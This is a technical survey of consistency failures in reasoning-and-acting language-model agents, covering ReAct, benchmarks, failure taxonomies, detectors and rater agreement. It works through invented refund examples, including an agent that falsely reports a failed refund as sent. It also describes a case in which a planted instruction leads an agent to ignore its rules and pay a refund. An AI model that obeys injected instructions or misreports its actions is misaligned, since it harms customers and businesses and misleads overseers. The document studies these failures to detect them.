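# Consistency failures in language-model agents that alternate reasoning and tool use

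## How a language-model agent alternates between reasoning and acting

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes reasoning, calls a tool, reads what the tool returns and reasons again, until it has an answer or the software around it stops the loop. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do research assistants that search the web. The loop gives the model access to information missing from its training data and lets it change things in the world. It also allows consistency failures that don't occur when a model answers in one go. The tool call may not follow from the reasoning before it, or the next piece of reasoning may ignore what the call returned. These failures differ from ignorance because the agent may already have had the right plan or the right information.

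### The parts of the loop

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This same process produces reasoning, answers and requests to run programs.

The context is the text the model receives when it produces its next output. For an agent, it holds the instructions, the task and some record of the steps so far. The network's weights stay fixed during the task, so a fact found at step 3 can affect step 30 only if it is still in the context, or if the agent saved it to a file and later reads it back.

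A tool is functionality that the model can request but cannot run. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of a weather tool that takes a location. When asked about the weather in Paris, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The developer's program, known as the harness, runs the call and sends the result back to the model along with the original question and the call itself. The harness also determines what else goes into the context.

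One cycle goes as follows:

1. The harness assembles the context from the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the task and the record so far.
2. The model writes a thought, which is text that prepares what comes next.
3. The model writes an action, usually a tool call with its arguments.
4. The harness executes the action and receives an observation, such as search results, an error message or the contents of a file.
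5. The harness adds the new material to the record and begins again.

Each such cycle is called a step. All the steps on one task form an episode, and the written record of an episode is its trajectory. A user turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does before replying, so an episode has several user turns if the user sends corrections.

The model writes both thoughts and actions as text, but the harness executes only the actions. A thought changes nothing outside the context, and the model can retract it in a later thought, whereas an action may already have had an outside effect, such as issuing a refund, by the time the model reconsiders it.

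### An episode in three steps

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its familiar form in *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting. For question answering, they let the model take three actions on Wikipedia. The action search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar titles if no such page exists. Like the find function in a browser, lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string. The third action, finish[answer], ends the episode.

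In one of their examples, the question mentions a song that the musician and satirist Allie Goertz wrote about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks whom Matt Groening named him after. The episode follows, with the thoughts paraphrased.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The song does not matter. I only need to find out whom Milhouse is named after, so I should search for Milhouse. | search[Milhouse] | Milhouse Van Houten is a recurring character in the animated series *The Simpsons*. Matt Groening created him and Pamela Hayden provides the voice. |
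| 2 | The passage does not give the origin of the name. I can look for the words "named after" on the page. | lookup[named after] | Milhouse was named after US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| 3 | That settles it: the answer is Richard Nixon. | finish[Richard Nixon] | None. The episode ends. |

Each step depends on the one before. The second thought responds to something missing from the first observation, the second action carries out that thought, and the final answer comes from the second observation. Any of these dependencies could fail. After its second thought, the model could write search[Milhouse] again and get back the same sentences. It could also skip the lookup and answer from memory, which would work here, because the reasoning-only version of the same example reaches Richard Nixon without tools. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that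 the steps leading to it were consistent with one another.

### The formal statement

Yao and colleagues start from the usual description of an agent in an environment. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set of possible actions A. It chooses according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which assigns a probability to each action given the context. The context is everything up to that point:

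cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, that is, any text whatever. An element âₜ of L is a thought. It does not affect the environment, so no observation comes back, and the only thing that changes is the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

After an ordinary action, the context gains both the action and its result, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). It is clearer to keep the word "action" for what the harness executes, although ReAct also treats a thought as a kind of action.

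The method adds L because some actions are hard to choose directly from the raw record. Getting from a long list of observations to the right next call may take a good deal of intermediate work, and a thought puts the result of that work into the context, where the policy can use it. But L is unbounded, and learning from scratch which of all possible texts would be useful is infeasible, so the method needs a model that has already learned a great deal about language.

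Under this definition, a thought affects the task only by changing the probabilities of what the model writes afterwards, so the next action can still contradict it. Suppose that after the second thought in the Milhouse episode, the policy gives lookup[named after] a probability of 95% and a repeated search[Milhouse] 5%. If the software samples from these probabilities, one run in twenty will contain a sensible thought followed by an action that contradicts it. How much thoughts shift the probabilities has to be measured by experiment.

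### What the ReAct experiments found

Yao and colleagues worked mainly with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and did not train it for the main comparison. They put a few human-written trajectories into the prompt, six for HotpotQA and three for Fever, and let the model continue in the same style. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and the task in Fever is to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers made the comparison prompts from the same trajectories, deleting the thoughts for acting only and the actions and observations for reasoning only, better known as chain-of-thought prompting.

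| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

These results are modest for a method that became the standard. ReAct beat acting alone by only about two points on each benchmark. On HotpotQA it scored below reasoning alone, and even below a prompt with no reasoning or tools. This is surely due in part to the search tool, which the researchers deliberately made weaker than the retrieval systems of the time. The best prompting score on HotpotQA, 35.1, came from running ReAct for up to seven steps and, if no answer appeared, taking the majority answer among 21 samples of reasoning alone. On Fever the reverse order did best, with 64.6. The model first sampled answers by reasoning alone, then searched Wikipedia if no answer won at least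 half of the votes. Systems trained for these benchmarks scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on Fever.

The gains were larger in tasks that required the agent to act as well as find information. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, and some of its tasks take an expert more than fifty steps. The best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of the games, while the best acting-only prompt solved 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and acting only 30.1%, while human experts reached 59.6%. In both environments, the model wrote thoughts only occasionally and chose when to write them. Yao and colleagues observed that without thoughts, the ALFWorld agent failed to divide its goal into smaller ones or lost track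 of the state of the house.

A variant for ALFWorld restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, with no reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. Its best prompt solved 53% of the games. The comparison with the unrestricted version supports the idea that the content of the thoughts also affects performance, though other researchers have since tested more directly whether interleaving reasoning with actions produces the gains.

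The error analysis bears more closely on consistency than the scores do. From the HotpotQA runs the researchers drew 50 trajectories with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones for each of ReAct and reasoning only, and labelled all 200 by hand. Among ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts. For reasoning only the picture was nearly the opposite, with invented facts behind 56% of the failures and reasoning errors behind 16%. In the remaining cases, a little under a third for each method, the answer was right but did not match the benchmark's label precisely. Leave those out and reasoning errors account for about two thirds of what really went wrong with ReAct. (The percentages are approximate; 47% of fifty is not a whole number of trajectories.)

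Access to Wikipedia removed one kind of error but left room for another. Among the reasoning errors, Yao and colleagues identified a frequent pattern that they saw only in ReAct, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and fails to leave the loop. They did not count these cases separately. They suspected that the cause was always choosing the most probable next token when generating text, but they did not test this. They also thought that the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation made the reasoning less flexible, and that an uninformative search tended to derail it.

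In an ALFWorld game that the agent had failed, a person deleted an invented sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and added some hints to a later one, and the agent then completed the task. This shows that changing the thoughts can change the actions that follow, although it was a single game and the hints gave the agent help it had not found for itself.

### How developers build the loop now

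In the original ReAct, the model imitated a format from its prompt, and an action was a line of text, such as Search[Milhouse], that a program had to find in the model's output. Both practices have since changed. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divide the history of tool use into three phases: prompting of frozen models in 2022 and 2023, then supervised training on examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning from 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the outputs that earned a high reward more probable. They argue that working systems will probably combine all three approaches.

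Tool calls now have a defined structure. In the scheme that OpenAI documents, the developer describes each tool with a name, an explanation of its use and a schema, which is a formal list of its arguments and their permitted types. The model's response then contains the call as a separate item with an identifier and with arguments in JSON, a standard format for data with named fields. The harness returns the output under the same identifier. A single response may contain several calls, in which case one thought precedes several actions. This structure makes it much easier to tell what the model has requested, but it does little for consistency. A schema can exclude a nonexistent temperature unit, but it still accepts a call for the weather in London after a thought about Paris.

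Models now learn to alternate reasoning and acting through training, rather than through the prompt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes this training for a family of open-weight models. The developers first fine-tuned the model on trajectories that alternate reasoning, actions and observations, keeping only those that passed quality checks, and then used reinforcement learning. They treat the model as the policy and everything outside its output, including the harness, as the environment. The reward combines task performance, speed and credit for particular behaviours along the way. The listed behaviours include well-formed tool calls and well-structured reasoning, but not agreement between a thought and the action that follows it. Each training example pairs one context with one output, and the model is not told whether the harness extended that context or rewrote it. A model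 trained this way presumably learns to be consistent from step to step to the extent that consistency increases its reward.

The result is usually called interleaved thinking. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model thinks once at the start, calls a calculator and then a database, and writes the answer. With interleaving, it also thinks after the calculator returns 7,500 and again after the database returns 5,200, then reports that the revenue is 44% above average. The tool calls and the answer are the same in both versions, but interleaving lets the model reason about each result before acting on it, which matters more when a result differs from what the plan assumed. Anthropic earlier promoted a "think" tool whose only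 function was to give its Claude models room to reason in the middle of a task, which is very close to ReAct's idea of treating a thought as an action. The company now recommends the built-in form of thinking in most cases.

Outsiders can no longer read the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models. In ReAct, the visible thought was the text the model continued from. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation current in November 2026, developers who use Claude receive at most a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Some of these models also write short progress updates between calls, which are meant for the person watching and are separate from the reasoning. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and offers summaries. Outsiders who compare such an agent's reasoning with its actions therefore have at most a summary of the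 reasoning to work from.

### Who determines whether earlier thoughts stay in the context

ReAct appended every thought to the context. Today, whether to keep earlier reasoning is a setting. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines both options. With retention, each step adds the reasoning, the action and the observation to the history, and without it, each step adds only the action and the observation. If the reasoning is dropped, the model sees what it did and what came back but has to work out again why it did it.

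Commercial services expect developers to keep the model's reasoning within a single user turn. Anthropic counts a whole sequence of tool calls as one turn of the model and requires developers to send its reasoning back, unaltered, with each tool result. Practice has shifted toward keeping reasoning between user turns as well. Anthropic's older models drop the reasoning from earlier turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, along with most of the company's other recent models, keep it by default. OpenAI has a setting that defaults to "current_turn" for models released before GPT-5.6 and to "all_turns" for the GPT-5.6 models. If the user in the Milhouse episode then asked about another character, an older model would see the earlier search and lookup but not the remark that the opening passage had been no help. MiniMax found that keeping the thoughts improved results, though this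 is not the only effect of keeping them.

Reasoning can also be lost unintentionally. OpenAI's service removes it when a developer switches model families mid-conversation. Since GPT-6.2, the service also removes reasoning when the harness edits anything that came before that reasoning, such as an old tool result. If a developer switches thinking on or off mid-turn, Anthropic's service disables it for that request without an error message. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the harness and the server as well as the model, so the same model may be more consistent in one product than in another.

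### The length of current tasks

ReAct's question-answering episodes rarely took more than a handful of steps, and fewer than 1% of the HotpotQA trajectories with correct answers took seven. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that present-day work can take hundreds of steps of reasoning and action, and that its training trajectories reach 192,000 tokens, with thousands of actions. In one test, the M2.7 model worked alone for 24 hours on each of 22 machine-learning competitions, and it earned medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average over three such trials. This result understates what agents can do at the end of 2026, because the developers compared M2.7 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since.

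In runs this long, the harness often cannot show the model everything that has happened. When MiniMax tested M2.7 on web research, the harness deleted every earlier reply and tool result once the record filled 30% of the maximum context, so that the search could continue.

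## What counts as a loss of consistency and how it is detected

An agent is consistent when the parts of its episode agree with one another. Naming the parts helps because an action that contradicts the thought just before it may well have a different cause from a plan that the agent lost forty steps ago. In the examples below, an invented agent handles returns for an online shop, and a customer wants a refund for a $40 kettle.

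| Parts that should agree | An episode in which they do not |
|---|---|
| Thought and action | The agent concludes that the shop owes the customer $40, then calls the refund tool with $60. |
| Thought and observation | The order record shows that the kettle arrived on 3 May. The next thought explains that it is still in transit. |
| Thought and earlier thought | At step 4 the agent writes that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and at step 9 that it accepts them for 14. It has read nothing about returns in between. |
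| Action and earlier action | The agent looks up the order, receives the record, and looks up the same order again. |
| Action and plan | The agent plans to ask the customer for confirmation before paying, then pays without asking. |
| Final report and what happened | The refund tool returns an error. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. |

If an agent's thought says to refund $40 but the agent refunds $60, that is a thought-action mismatch. Evidence neglect means that the agent reasons or acts as if it had not received a relevant observation, such as when it treats a kettle as in transit after seeing that it was delivered. A second lookup is a loop if it has the same arguments and returns the same record. One event can be more than one type of failure. For example, a payment without confirmation may contradict both the plan and the latest thought.

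*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) documents a real case of two contradictory thoughts. RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent running on the now very old model GPT-3.5, wrote that its fix had worked and all tests had passed. One step later, it wrote that the previous fixes had failed and the bug remained.

### Errors and changes of mind

A consistent agent can still be wrong. If a shop's policy page is out of date, an agent may read it correctly, reason from it correctly, pay the customer what it decided to pay and report the payment truthfully, yet still pay money the shop did not owe. Consistency can therefore be checked from the trajectory alone, without the correct answer that a check for error needs. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applies this to language models playing poker. The models write down their estimates, a rule and a decision, and Wang checks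 whether the decision follows from the estimates and the rule, without having to judge how the hand should be played.

Agents also change course for good reasons. For example, an agent may plan to refund a bank card, learn that the card has expired, and offer store credit instead. A change is justified if something the agent read since the earlier step supports it. In the RepairAgent case, if a failing test result arrived between the two thoughts, the later thought was a correction and the fault lay in the earlier claim of success. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* reports notable divergence between thoughts in 37 of 40 RepairAgent trajectories and in 34 of 40 from OpenHands, another coding agent, with both good and bad effects. Counting every change as a failure would therefore greatly overstate how inconsistent both agents were.

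### Variation between runs

Repeatability is worth measuring, but it is a property of a set of episodes, while the kinds of consistency in the table are properties of a single episode. Two runs of the same task can each be coherent throughout and still end differently, one with a refund and the other with a replacement kettle. Conversely, an agent that falls into the same loop every time is perfectly repeatable.

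The usual measure comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. Their benchmark puts an agent to work in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a written policy, tools that read and change a database, and a language model in the role of the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

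pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose three runs out of four succeeded. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, its chance of succeeding in all eight independent runs of a task, called pass^8, is only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90% per run, but its pass^8 is 90%.

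The best agent in the 2024 experiments, which used GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks per run, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved many tasks nearly every time. The researchers set the agent to choose its most probable output and let the simulated customer vary, so presumably much of the variation came from how the customer phrased the request.

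GPT-4o is long out of date, but agents were still unreliable in early 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They score the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The score is 0 when p is 50%, 0.64 when p is 90%, and 1 for an agent that always fails. They score separately whether repeated runs use similar actions and whether those actions come in a similar order.

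An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) identifies 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently across runs of a hard question, 52 of which were scored as incorrect. This result was partly due to the scoring method. Under a different measure of overlap with the reference answer, consistent runs on hard questions no longer did worse than inconsistent ones.

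### How three taxonomies divide one episode

Most published counts of agent failures rest on taxonomies built for other purposes. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. It sorts failures into three categories and connects each type of failure with skills the agent lacks, such as keeping track of state or correcting itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merges more than sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, but labels no trajectories of its own. MAST, the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), has 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems. One of them, reasoning-action mismatch, accounts for 13.2% of the failures.

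Suppose the shop's agent requests a $60 refund after writing $40 in its thought. The tool rejects the amount. The agent repeats the call, gets the same rejection and tells the customer that the refund went through. The three taxonomies would divide this episode roughly as follows.

| | TRACE | Albayaydh and colleagues | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level categories | Action–plan; monitoring; outcome evaluation | Tool calls and their parameters; planning and constraints; decline over long tasks; coordination between agents; safety and security; validity of measurement | Specification and system design; misalignment between agents; verification and termination |
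| $60 after a thought that says $40 | Action–plan | Tool calls and their parameters | Misalignment between agents |
| The same rejected call again | Monitoring | Tool calls and their parameters, or decline over long tasks | Specification and system design |
| The false report | Outcome evaluation | No obvious place | Verification and termination |

The scheme of Albayaydh and colleagues classifies $60 as an incorrect argument value like any other and does not record the thought that preceded it. Elsewhere, they remark that turning an intention into an executable call seems to be a separate source of failure. They also match MAST's categories, including its verification failures, to their clusters on coordination and on the validity of measurement. Verification failures fit poorly there, because the measurement cluster covers whether benchmark scores mean what they appear to mean, not whether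 an agent checks its own refund.

MAST does cover mismatches between reasoning and action, but it classifies them as misalignment between agents even when a single agent produces both. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) still applies MAST's labels to ReAct agents. Repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs (71% and 59% with Gemini 3 Flash), so finding a failure mode in a run does not mean that it caused the run to fail. A taxonomy in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) fits single agents better, with separate categories for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning and steps repeated without justification.

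The rule for assigning labels matters as much as the categories. *Aegis* (2025) labels only the first unsuccessful subtask of a failed run and skips any error that the agent repairs without harm to the outcome. Under this rule, the refund episode would get one label, or none if the agent had read the rejection and changed $60 to $40.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much such a rule can change the results. The study used solutions to mathematics problems written without tools. Its main category covers solutions in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it, which is close to a conflict between a thought and an earlier thought. Half of the failures showed evidence for more than one category, and the program assigned whichever of those it tested first. Changing only the order of the tests moved the main category's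 share of all failures between 26.4% and 76.4%.

### Methods of detection

An exact rule, such as a program that reports two calls with the same name and arguments, needs the least computation of any detector. It gives the same verdict every time, but it doesn't take into account why the agent repeated the call. A coding agent has good reason to run the same tests before and after an edit, so the detectors in *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) exempt justified repeats of this kind. Measured against human labels on coding tasks, the detector for duplicate steps had a precision of 0.86 (the share of its reports that were right) and a recall of 0.85 (the share of real duplicates that it found). The detectors did worse on defects that depend on the structure of the whole workflow.

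Exact-match rules also fail to flag a search for "kettle return policy" followed by one for "return policy kettles" as a repeat. Measures of text similarity catch this pair by scoring how much two strings overlap or how close they are in meaning. But they wrongly flag a request for lines 1 to 100 of a file followed by one for lines 101 to 200, because the requests look nearly identical even though they return different text. These measures also require someone to choose the threshold above which two texts count as the same.

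Applying a rule to a thought is harder because the program must first identify what the thought concludes. Wang tried two ways of doing this. The first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. By this method, the action contradicted the conclusion in 26.4% of the decisions the program could read from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The second used an explicit line that named the decision, and the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase search misread sentences that mention several moves, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger", so the larger figures are hard to trust. The smaller figures may not apply to most agents, which write no such line, because a model that has just written down its decision may be more likely to follow it.

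Human readers can follow thoughts that no rule can parse, but they see only the text they are given, which for the leading commercial models is at most a summary of the reasoning. They are also slow and expensive, so other language models, known as judges, now do much of the labelling. For MAST, a judge agreed with human experts on 94% of labels. Judges have biases, however, including one that is a serious problem for detecting mismatches between thoughts and actions. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) studied models that bargain over how to split a sum of money. Some gave circular or conflicting reasons for their offers, but the judge still marked them as consistent as long as the offer was valid under the rules. Human annotators disagreed.

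The methods above rely on what the agent wrote, whereas forced answers test what it would do if it had to stop thinking. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after step i, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. Repeating this after every step gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. If the answer stops changing early in the series, the later reasoning did not change the decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares such answers with the guesses of a second model that reads the same unfinished reasoning, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forces a choice among four actions to see how an agent's preferences develop. The method needs access to the raw reasoning and a short list of possible answers. It also creates a situation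 that never occurs in normal use, so a forced answer may differ from any answer the model would have reached by itself.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's hidden state, the list of numbers each layer produces for every token. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) takes the hidden state z at the last token of a tool call and estimates the probability that the call is wrong as σ(w·z + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned from labelled calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could predict whether a task required a tool in all six models tested. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When one model, Llama 3.1 8B, was told to reason first, its tool-calling score fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, though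 the probe could still detect the need for a tool from its hidden state.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the model uses it. Probing also requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. Because probes are trained on labels, errors in the labels can also make their results wrong.

### How far the raters agree

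Since so much rests on labels, researchers usually report how well two raters agree. Raw agreement is misleading when the thing they look for is rare, because two raters who almost always say "no" will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

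Suppose two people read 100 steps and each marks 10 of them as thought-action mismatches. Both mark the same 5 steps and both leave 85 unmarked, so Pₒ is 0.90. If they had placed their marks at random, their expected agreement would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each had marked 50 steps, with 45 in common, Pₒ would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

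*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Two model judges agreed 80% of the time on whether wrong reasoning had driven a decision, but kappa was only 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. When labels are very rare, kappa can fall to zero or below even if the raters hardly ever disagree, as it did for two kinds of violation in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) recommends computing 2Pₒ − 1 alongside kappa. This measure is 0.80 in both versions of the invented example, so it doesn't fall when labels are rare, but it also doesn't show that the raters had only half of their rare finds in common.

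Raters tend to agree well on whether something went wrong but much less on what it was. MAST's human annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, and its judge reached 0.77 against them. In the mathematics study, Beesetty had native speakers of eleven languages assess 179 solutions that a model judge had already labelled. Kappa between the people and the judge was 0.932 for whether the answer was correct and 0.093 for whether the solution had dropped something noted earlier in it.

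A second group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well, with a kappa of 0.659 on the cases where they gave a definite verdict, which suggests that the category is not too vague to use. When Beesetty gave the same judge model the exact instructions that the people had received, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases it could decide. Most of the disagreement had come from the wording of the prompt. A low kappa between a judge model and people is therefore a reason to check the judge's instructions before abandoning the category. A failure rate from a judge that nobody has compared with people deserves little weight.

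### Why the first visible error need not be the cause

A correct label on a step does not show that the step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, concludes that it should pay, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a confirmation. The refund call is the first visible error, but it carries out a decision made in the previous step. Because the thought and action agree, a check for mismatches between them would find nothing. The cause can also lie much further back. *Error Trace Regression* describes a planning error at step 3 that corrupts the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails.

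Readers of a trajectory often disagree about where the failure began. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently chose the same point of failure in 74% of 536 cases. In *ReCast* (2026), three model judges agreed less often, choosing the same root-cause step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs, or about half.

Replaying the episode is a better test. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulate the back office of an online shop, which they can restore to its exact state before any step. A model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. Because the agent might have recovered anyway, the researchers also replay its original action five times from the same point and subtract the resulting success rate from the rate with the replacement. On 62 failures with an average of 66 steps, the best of 13 models,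 Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When a strong model had to intervene at the last step, its score was 17.1 points lower than when it could choose the step, which suggests that by the end it was often too late for a single action to help.

Replay identifies a step at which someone could still have prevented the failure, which may not be the step that first caused it. If the shop's agent misreads the policy at step 2 and refunds the wrong amount at step 8, correcting the amount at step 8 repairs the run, even though the mistake began at step 2. Replay also requires an environment that researchers can reset, which rules out most episodes in which the agent has paid real money or written to a real customer.

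## Actions that do not follow from the stated reasoning

A thought-action mismatch occurs when an agent's action does not carry out the decision announced in the preceding thought, or does not follow from that thought's premises and rules. If the thought announces no decision, only the second condition applies. If the thought announces one action but supports only other actions, whatever the agent does next is a mismatch.

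A vague thought permits more actions than a specific one. "I should look up the order" permits one call, while "I need more information" permits dozens, so almost no call would contradict it. An agent that writes vaguely will therefore show few mismatches, and an agent that writes nothing before acting will show none. An action can also match an unsound thought. If the thought overlooks what the order record shows, the failure is evidence neglect, even if the action matches the thought.

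### Where the break lies

In the kettle example, the customer paid $40 and the shop's rules allow a full refund. The agent can go wrong at three points between these premises and the finished tool call.

| Break | What the thought concludes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | The price was $40 and the refund is full, so I should pay back $60. | Refunds $60 |
| Different action | I should pay back $40. | Sends a replacement kettle |
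| Garbled call | I should pay back $40. | Calls the refund tool with 4000, in cents, when the tool expects dollars |

A program that compares the announced decision with the action can catch a different action or a garbled call, but it will miss a wrong conclusion, because in that case the agent did what it had decided to do. The remedies differ too. A clearer description of the refund tool might prevent the error with cents, but it would not stop an agent from reasoning its way from $40 to $60.

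A different action can be hard to distinguish from a garbled call. If the agent decides in its reasoning to refund $40 and then calls the refund tool with $60, the tool and the order are right and only the amount is wrong, so it seems reasonable to count the call as garbled. But the trajectory would look the same if the agent had switched to $60 without writing that in its reasoning.

The harness can also create an apparent mismatch. Wang's poker program substitutes a fallback move when it cannot parse the model's reply. Wang excluded these moves from the main analysis because the model had not chosen them.

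### A thought that lists two options

Suppose the agent writes that it could send a replacement kettle or refund the $40, and then refunds the $40. If the thought gives no reason to prefer either option, both belong to P and there is no mismatch, regardless of the order in which the agent listed them. If the thought also says that a replacement is better because the customer still needs a kettle, the refund is a mismatch.

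A mismatch is harder to classify when the thought contains reasons but no decision. For example, the agent might list both options, note that the customer still needs a kettle and that the shop has one in stock, and then refund the money without having stated a choice. This still fits the definition of a mismatch, because the stated reasons support a replacement. But the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may have settled on a replacement and then produced a different call, and the text doesn't show which. The three-way split therefore can't classify this case unless the agent has to write down its decision.

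### Hand labels from coding agents

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Islem Bouzenia and Michael Pradel looked for mismatches between reasoning and action in real attempts to fix software bugs. They randomly selected 40 trajectories from each of three agents, about ten successful and thirty failed, for a total of 2,822 steps. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, while OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used other models that predate reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend reasoning models for future coding agents. All three agents they studied are far behind the coding agents of late 2026.

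The researchers converted the logs into a common format of thoughts, actions and results, then labelled about 14,000 pairs by hand. They paired each thought with the action in the same step and with the next thought, each action with the next action, and each result with the thought and the action that followed it. They developed the labels as they read and discussed unclear cases. "Misalignment" means that an action does not follow from its thought. "Contradiction" means that a thought conflicts with the previous one, as when the agent first says a bug is in function A and then says it is in function B. "Divergence" means that a thought only moves on to a different matter.

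| Agent | Misaligned actions, all runs (%) | Successful runs (%) | Failed runs (%) | Contradictory thoughts, all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

Misaligned actions were rare in every agent but more frequent in failed runs. AutoCodeRover's figures come from very few cases because its runs averaged only six steps, and 3.7% of roughly 240 steps is about nine. Nearly all contradictions occurred in RepairAgent, where they were equally common in successful and failed runs.

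Counting whole runs makes the link between misaligned actions and failure look stronger. Among RepairAgent's runs, 12 of the 30 failures contained at least one misaligned action, compared with 1 of the 10 successes. A good part of this difference is due to length, since failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22, which gave the failed runs more chances to include a misaligned action.

If every step had an independent 0.8% chance of misalignment, the rate in the successful runs, then 16% of 22-step runs and 27% of 40-step runs would contain at least one misaligned step. The rest of the difference comes from the gap between 0.8% and 1.4%, and the lower figure is based on only ten runs. Bouzenia and Pradel caution that their correlations do not establish causes.

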